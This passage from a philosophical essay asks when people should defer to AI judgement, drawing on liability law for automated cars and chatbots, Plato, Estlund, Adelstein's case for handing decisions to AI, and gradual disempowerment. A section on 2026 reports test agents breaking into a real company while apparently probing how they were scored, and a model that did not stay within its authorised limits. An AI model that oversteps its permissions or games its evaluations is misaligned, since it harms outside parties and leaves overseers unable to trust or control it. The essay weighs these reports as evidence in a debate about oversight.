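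The threat of a lawsuit probably makes advisers more careful, but their error rates already reflect that care, so we shouldn't count it twice. Accountability can be evidence of quality as well as protection against failure, since a firm that offers to cover its customers' losses presumably doesn't expect many of them. That evidence is most useful to Joan on questions where she can't find a track record.

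### Ignoring a better judge

Joan might also deserve blame for not following good advice. Suppose her father has fallen and hit his head. She consults a system that she knows is much better than she is at such judgements, and its advice is to call an ambulance. He says he is fine and hates fuss, so she doesn't call, and by morning he is seriously ill. I think her sister could rightly blame her. Joan knew that the advice was more reliable than her own judgement, following it would have been little trouble, and her father bore the risk, all of which would be much the same if the advice had come from a nurse.

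The verdict changes if any of these details change. If Joan ignores good advice about her own job, she may be foolish, but others have much less reason to complain, unless they depend on her salary. If she has no good grounds for thinking the system is better, she can't be at fault merely because it is. And if a paramedic had just examined her father and told her something the system didn't know, she might reasonably decide not to call, even if he later became ill.

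We should judge her by what she knew, not by how things turned out. If she ignored the system out of pride and her father woke up well, she still took the same risk with him and was lucky. The family would probably never discuss it, because people rarely ask for explanations when nothing has gone wrong.

Institutions can make this worse. Imagine that Dr Mehta's hospital investigates every harmful decision in which a doctor overrode the system, but none in which the doctor followed it. She faces 50 cases like the exceptional ones described earlier, where she knows a fact that the system lacks. She would be right in 99 per cent of such cases, and the system in 50 per cent. If she follows the system, about 25 patients will get the wrong treatment, and nobody will blame her. If she overrides it, the expected number falls to 0.5, but she risks her career if she gets even one case wrong. A doctor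 who wants to protect herself will therefore follow the system even in the cases where it is least reliable.

The hospital should therefore ask doctors what they knew and why they decided as they did, whether they followed the system or overrode it. It should also investigate some decisions that turned out well. Otherwise its rules about blame will push doctors to defer to the system much more than any argument from track records supports.

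### The law on driving

The law on responsibility is more developed for driving than for advice. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a scheme for authorising cars to drive themselves. To qualify, a car must be able to travel autonomously "safely and legally" in the places where it is meant to drive itself. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the government's draft safety standard is that of a careful and competent human driver, which is much more demanding than matching the average driver.

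If Joan sits at the wheel of an authorised car with its self-driving feature on, the Act calls her the user-in-charge. Under section 47, she commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, with some exceptions. An authorised company is responsible for the driving instead. Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager's Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* explains that she keeps other duties and must be able to take over when the car prompts her to. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* adds that a 2018 law made insurers responsible for compensating victims of accidents involving automated vehicles. The British scheme therefore separates the question of who must pay from the question of who has committed an offence, and it avoids blaming Joan for driving that she didn't do.

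Other people can still be at fault. Mondaq gives the example of a lorry that leaves its depot with mud on a sensor and then fails to detect another vehicle. Investigators would want to know whether the system malfunctioned and who let the lorry out in that state.

Much of this is still a plan. Parliament has to approve the final safety standard, and Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says wider use of approved vehicles is expected only from 2027. In July 2026 the government laid regulations before Parliament to reserve terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for authorised or listed vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) says misleading marketing can make drivers think they don't need to watch the road.

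The American case Benavides v. Tesla, reported by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), shows what can happen without such a clear division. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its Autopilot feature on. When he bent down to pick up his phone, the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

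Tesla has appealed, and as of 9 November 2026 it was still asking the appeal court to throw out the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Her estate and Angulo argue that Tesla misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was and that defects in the car contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $129 million.

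The jury's answer seems sensible in principle, whatever the right amount of damages is. McGee took his eyes off the road, but a company that encourages drivers to trust a system too much can share the blame. If the verdict stands, it might also affect cases about chatbots that give overconfident career advice, although a court would have to accept that bad advice is similar enough to a dangerous car.

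### The law on advice

No comparable scheme covers a chatbot that advises Joan to resign. Nobody has to certify that it advises as well as a careful and competent person, and that standard would be hard to define.

The clearest ruling on chatbot advice is Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), in which the airline's chatbot described a bereavement refund that didn't exist. The airline suggested in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the information on its website, including the chatbot's answers. It awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The principle is good, but few mistakes in advice are as easy to prove or to value in dollars.

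Joan would face more obstacles. Chatbot companies commonly warn users that answers may be wrong and are no substitute for professional advice. Such a warning doesn't always protect the company. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business can't use its terms to exclude liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence. That rule wouldn't cover Joan's claim, which would be for lost salary. She would also have to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that the advice was negligent, and that she would have stayed at her firm without it.

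Courts have been stricter with professionals who pass on a chatbot's errors. In Mata v. Avianca (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge said lawyers may use AI but must make sure their filings are accurate. These lawyers weren't in a moral crumple zone, because they could have looked up the cases before relying on them, and their clients and the court were entitled to assume they had. So if Joan's solicitor uses a chatbot to advise her, she can still hold the solicitor responsible.

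Chatbot makers have faced lawsuits over serious harm. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had become attached to a companion chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed claims that the app was a defective product to go ahead, but only where they concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided who was at fault. The distinction between design and ideas could matter a lot for advice, because a tendency to flatter users looks like a matter of design, while a single bad suggestion about a marriage looks more like an idea.

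The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Injured people won't have to prove that a maker was negligent, only that a defect in the product caused the harm. But the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses, so a user who resigned on bad advice couldn't use it to recover her salary. Its preamble also says that information is not a product. If a chatbot told someone with bleeding around the brain to lie down in a dark room, a court would have to decide whether the software was defective or had merely supplied false information. The directive wouldn't help Joan, because she lives in Britain.

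A human adviser may not be much easier to hold liable. If Ruth tells Peter to leave his wife and he regrets it, he can't sue her either, but he can ask her why she said it, and as Sparrow emphasises, she has to stand behind her words. If Joan leaves her job and regrets it, she will probably have to bear the loss herself, whoever advised her. But she can ask the scheme to confirm the pension figure in writing before she resigns, so that she has someone to complain to if it is wrong.

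## Whether better judgement gives AI a claim to decide for everyone

If Joan resigns on a chatbot's advice, she has made the choice and will bear most of the loss herself, but many decisions also affect people who didn't make them. Suppose the river in her town floods more often each decade, and the council has to decide where to build a barrier. One plan would protect the town centre but send more water towards Weir Lane, where Peter lives. An AI system recommends that plan, and it predicts floods much better than the council's engineers do. Joan can't accept the recommendation while Peter ignores it, because they will live with the same barrier. When Peter drove her home from the wedding, she had chosen both the driver and the destination, whereas the people of the town are more like coach passengers who never agreed on either.

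The argument that the best driver should take the wheel anyway is very old. In *The Republic*, Plato describes a ship whose captain is strong but rather deaf and short-sighted, and knows little about navigation. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has learned how, and they deny that anyone could teach it. They drug the captain and take over the ship. They call anyone who helps them a fine pilot, and dismiss the one man who has studied the stars, winds and seasons as a useless star-gazer. Plato thinks cities treat philosophers the same way. He adds that the navigator shouldn't have to beg the crew to let him steer, because they should come to him as the sick go to a doctor.

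This is a good argument against letting the loudest sailor steer, but it depends on everyone wanting to reach the same port. Knowing the stars helps a navigator reach Rhodes, but not decide whether the ship should go there. Plato would answer that true philosophers also know what is good. But the crew would then have to recognise a true philosopher, and they are no better placed to do that than Joan was to recognise a good career adviser.

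Plato imagines a man who keeps a powerful animal and learns what soothes it and what angers it. The man calls this knowledge wisdom, and calls whatever the animal enjoys "good". Plato is mocking teachers who repeat the public's opinions back to it, but a chatbot that has learned to please its users would fit the description quite well. A town that chose its navigator by popularity might appoint someone who is skilled only at pleasing people.

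### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) rejects this argument's conclusion. He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better than the rest of us at recognizing them, but he denies that this puts those people in charge: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the step from knowing best to ruling the expert/boss fallacy. Even a doctor, he points out, gets her right to operate mainly from the patient's consent rather than her expertise.

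Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund needs some other basis for authority. He proposes that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, even if some of those views are mistaken. A Nazi's objection doesn't count, because Nazism isn't a reasonable view. Suppose, though, that the Pope really did know God's will. Atheists would be wrong to doubt him, but Estlund thinks the state still couldn't legitimately force them to obey laws that only Catholic doctrine could justify. Similarly, the flood system might be the best judge of where the water should go, and Peter might still reasonably doubt that it is.

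Estlund still thinks accuracy matters. If fairness were enough, the council could toss a coin, which treats everyone equally by giving nobody any influence over the result. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer has a duty to hold a prisoner whom a jury has convicted, even if the jury made a mistake, partly because trials tend to find the truth. Similarly, Estlund thinks a democratic law can, within limits, bind people who correctly believe it is unjust, because the democratic procedure does better than chance and no more accurate procedure would be acceptable to all reasonable people.

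In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan objects that "because I know best" is a much better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that appealing to what is generally acceptable comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Caplan has a point, because if Peter's street loses the vote by 9,000 to 400, the majority has bossed him just as much as a machine would have. Estlund concedes this in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), but says that some bosses are legitimate. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he argues against the experts on the ground that reasonable citizens could doubt them, whether or not he doubts them himself.

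That reply depends on who counts as reasonable, and Estlund doesn't give a full list. A defender of the flood system could argue that it is unreasonable to doubt an adviser with an excellent public record. This seems right about the height of the river. If the system has predicted it to within five centimetres for ten winters, a resident who prefers his own hunch has little reason to complain. But no record could show that the town should flood Weir Lane to save the shops, so the argument doesn't apply to the part of the decision that Peter most objects to.

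*Authority and Expertise* gives a different reason to doubt that experts have authority over everyone. An expert's directives help people only if following them is easier than working out what to do on their own. In a society with many outlooks, people may have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts, or they may have reason to obey different ones. This could easily happen with AI. Joan might have good grounds for trusting one company's model and Peter for trusting another's, but this would not give either model a claim to decide for the other person.

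### When refusing would be wrong

These objections seem much weaker if the river will flood tonight. Estlund's theory in *Normative consent and authority* allows for such cases. On the traditional view, nobody has authority over you unless you consent. But consent given at gunpoint doesn't count, and Estlund argues that some refusals don't count either. On his account, if it would be wrong to refuse someone's authority, you are under it just as if you had agreed, even if nobody asked you.

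Suppose a coach crashes, and a nurse among the passengers tells an unhurt man to hold a bandage and do as she says. On Estlund's theory, she has authority over him even if he refuses, because he ought to agree. By the same reasoning, if only the flood system can get people out of Weir Lane in time, Peter may have a duty to follow its instruction to leave.

But the nurse has authority partly because everyone can see that people are hurt, she asks for very little, and she has no further claim on the man once the ambulance arrives. It is harder to justify obedience in an emergency that only the system can detect, because the passengers can't check for themselves that there is one. People who want power have often announced emergencies. The danger of a catastrophe can therefore justify letting a better judge take charge of a rescue, but to justify letting it run the town afterwards, someone would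 have to show that refusing would still be wrong after the danger had passed.

### The case for handoff

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for a handoff, in which humans transfer most of society's high-stakes decisions to AI systems. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay while a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. He wants to hand decisions only to AIs that think carefully about ethics and revise their values when they find good reasons to.

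He gives three arguments. The first is that AIs could be more virtuous than people, because developers can build them with moral aims, whereas no such aims guided human evolution. The second is that AIs will be far more intelligent, and the future will bring problems that people may be unable to solve, such as how to stop small groups from using new technology to threaten everyone. The third is that very rapid technological progress may force society to make decisions faster than any human can.

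The argument from virtue is the weakest at present. Adelstein thinks AIs are already nicer and friendlier than people, but a friendly manner is poor evidence of virtue in systems that tend to take their users' side. The argument from speed is strong for urgent decisions but weak for those that can wait. Somebody may have to close a flood gate within seconds, but a town can spend a year deciding whose land should flood first.

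Adelstein doesn't propose to hand over now. He sets six conditions:

1. Alignment: there is strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly scheming.
2. Philosophical aptitude: they want to find out what is right, and are good at it.
3. No lock-in: they remain willing to change their values for good reasons.
4. Coherence: their preferences are stable unless they have reason to change them.
5. Intelligence: they are capable enough for the decisions they will make, and vastly superior to humans before they take over most of them.
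6. Testing: they have done well at less important tasks, such as running a company, and then in a period when humans make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with them.

He also compares AIs with the people who would otherwise decide, not with ideal rulers. Every past society he can think of did things we now find appalling, and he thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. He thinks advice alone wouldn't solve this, because people ignore moral advice they dislike. For example, many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. He says a human veto would be like letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

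The comparison with chess has the same weakness as Plato's ship. Carlsen and the beginner both want checkmate, so every veto that Carlsen wouldn't have made himself is probably a mistake, but citizens disagree about what they are trying to achieve. Adelstein describes two respectable theories of how to value future populations, and says that the best world according to one might be actively bad according to the other. If philosophers who have spent their careers on the question can't agree, a citizen who doubts the AI's answer seems reasonable by almost any standard. Adelstein also expects AIs to correct the moral errors that people least want to give up. Handing decisions to AI would then be most valuable where people would find it hardest to accept, so his case conflicts with Estlund's.

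### Who would lose their vote

One of Adelstein's answers to the charge that a handoff would disenfranchise people is that we already hand power to elected representatives. But voters can remove a representative after a few years. He recommends that an early handoff also be reversible, through something like a constitutional convention. The comparison is fair only if that procedure would work against a system that by then ran most of the government. Forethought's podcast about the essay also discusses the opposite idea, that humanity should bind itself to a decision it can't later undo.

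Another answer is that AIs that are better than us at moral reasoning would know if disenfranchising humans were wrong, and would then leave us more control. That may be true, but it gives no reassurance to a citizen who doubts the system's judgement, because it relies on that same judgement to settle whether the system should have authority.

Adelstein also suggests a compromise in which humans control the solar system and AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Joan and Peter would probably give up distant galaxies willingly. The compromise would answer much of Estlund's objection, since people could reasonably accept it. It would also leave the barrier, and every other decision about life on Earth, to humans.

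His most ambitious answer is that most future minds may be digital. If AIs can be conscious and have interests, he argues, a society that denies them political rights disenfranchises far more beings than a handoff would, and one that grants those rights will end up with AIs making nearly all decisions. The principle is decent, but nobody has shown that any AI is conscious, and giving AIs the vote raises a problem that human voting doesn't. In a country with 50 million voters, a company could win every election by running 60 million copies of a model it had trained to share its interests. Even if each copy deserved the same consideration as Joan, somebody would have to decide who may make copies and what goals they may train into the copies.

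Finally, Adelstein argues that the stakes could outweigh any harm from losing a vote, because billions of beings might benefit for every human who lost one. He thinks the value of democracy may lie mostly in its results. If so, and if the AIs would govern that much better, keeping humans in charge is hard to defend.

### The alignment condition in 2026

Two events since he published the essay bear on the first condition. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into a real company, Hugging Face, according to an August report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

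Neither event shows that the models were plotting to take power. METR thought the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test scored them, and OpenAI's tests caught the problem with the newer model before its release. But Adelstein's own example of good evidence is AIs behaving well in important situations where they could misbehave. The agents in July had such an opportunity, and many of them misbehaved. Some of the most capable systems of 2026 clearly don't meet his condition. This doesn't refute his argument, since he says we should wait until AIs do meet it.

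Suppose, using invented numbers, that humans left in charge have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this century, that aligned AIs would have a 2 per cent chance, and that misaligned AIs would certainly cause one. Handing over then lowers the total risk only if the chance that the AIs are misaligned is below about 8 per cent. If the human risk is spread evenly over the century, a ten-year delay adds a little under one percentage point to the total risk, so it would be worth waiting if testing during those years made misalignment even one percentage point less likely. Waiting would add much more risk if most of the danger came in the next few years, as the argument from speed implies.

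### One mistake made a million times

Even aligned AIs would sometimes be wrong, and when everybody relies on one adviser, its mistakes can affect them all at once. Drivers who choose their own routes make different mistakes, most of which other people can absorb. But if they all follow one navigation system that lists a collapsed bridge as open, it could send them all to that bridge.

Suppose a million savers each choose a pension fund every year. Each has a 10 per cent chance of choosing one that fails, and their errors are independent, so about 100,000 lose their money each year. A public scheme that can rescue up to 200,000 people a year rescues them all. Now suppose they all follow a single AI adviser that picks a bad fund only 2 per cent of the time. On average, only 20,000 people a year lose their money. But because the adviser gives everyone the same answer, nobody loses anything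 in 49 years out of 50, and all million lose their money in the other year. The scheme rescues 200,000 of them, leaving 800,000 with nothing to retire on. The chance of at least one such year in 50 is about 64 per cent.

In this example, the AI is a much better judge than the savers, yet relying on it leaves more people ruined. The example exaggerates the contrast, because people's mistakes are never fully independent. They read the same newspapers and buy houses in the same booms. An adviser that took account of each saver's circumstances also wouldn't give everyone the same answer. But sharing an adviser makes mistakes harder to discover, because savers who all choose the same fund can't find out that they chose badly by seeing their neighbours do better.

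As a safeguard, Adelstein proposes letting AIs from different companies decide only when they agree, to stop any one company from promoting its own interests. This would also catch some errors. But, as with the several chatbots Joan might consult, agreement is weak evidence when the systems share a fault. If half of each system's errors had a common cause, such as texts they had all learned from, requiring agreement would only about halve the risk of error.

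### Handing over without deciding to

Adelstein's conditions also depend on somebody checking them before people hand over control of anything important. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of society without any clear point at which to make that check, and without any AI seeking power.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that the systems need people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers as pay. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence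 protects people more than voting does, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it.

If AI does most of the work, that protection weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state in this position to one that lives on oil revenue and can neglect its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. Each step towards this could be sensible, because a firm that insists on human approval loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps human analysts falls behind its rivals. Obvious remedies, such as taxing AI companies to give everyone an income, can also backfire, because people will depend on the state more than ever when it no longer needs them. Sharma and colleagues suggest an earlier stage, in which people who have let an AI distort their values still do better at work than people who manage without one. A growing share of important work would then reflect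 values that nobody really holds.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that aligned AI could disempower everyone. Humans would own the AIs and receive the income from them, and could ask truthful AIs to warn them where things were heading. The few people running the leading countries and companies would have strong reasons to cooperate before they lost control. The essay therefore guesses that this outcome is about a tenth as likely as a few people holding extreme power, or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. It adds that handing decisions to aligned AI might be very good for us.

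The reply makes total disempowerment seem less likely, but it isn't much comfort to Joan, who owns no AI company. Formal ownership may also protect people less than it appears. Britain's tax office, for example, still collects money in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls this the "Phase 2" problem, because it would remain after developers had solved alignment.

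In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises the more basic objection that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out resistance and conflict. People act on what they expect, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. They may turn against AI long before it could disempower them. That seems likely, and it is a good reason not to treat the scenario as a forecast. But strikes work because employers need workers, and protests often succeed because soldiers won't fire on the crowd. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance will work best while AI still depends on people, which is also when the danger is hardest to see.

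Adelstein replies that even a gradual handoff would involve some definite decisions, such as whether to let AIs control the legal system. A society could check at those points whether his conditions were met. But by then it might have few people left who could do the work if the conditions were not met.

Joan's town faces the same problem on a small scale. The council could sensibly let the system open and close the flood gates, because seconds matter and everyone agrees what the gates are for. It could also keep an annual vote on whose land floods first, so that Peter and his neighbours have a chance to change it. But if the system won't carry out the council's decision, the vote has little effect unless someone can still work the gates by hand. The town would have to keep paying and training people to do that through all the years when the system did the job better.
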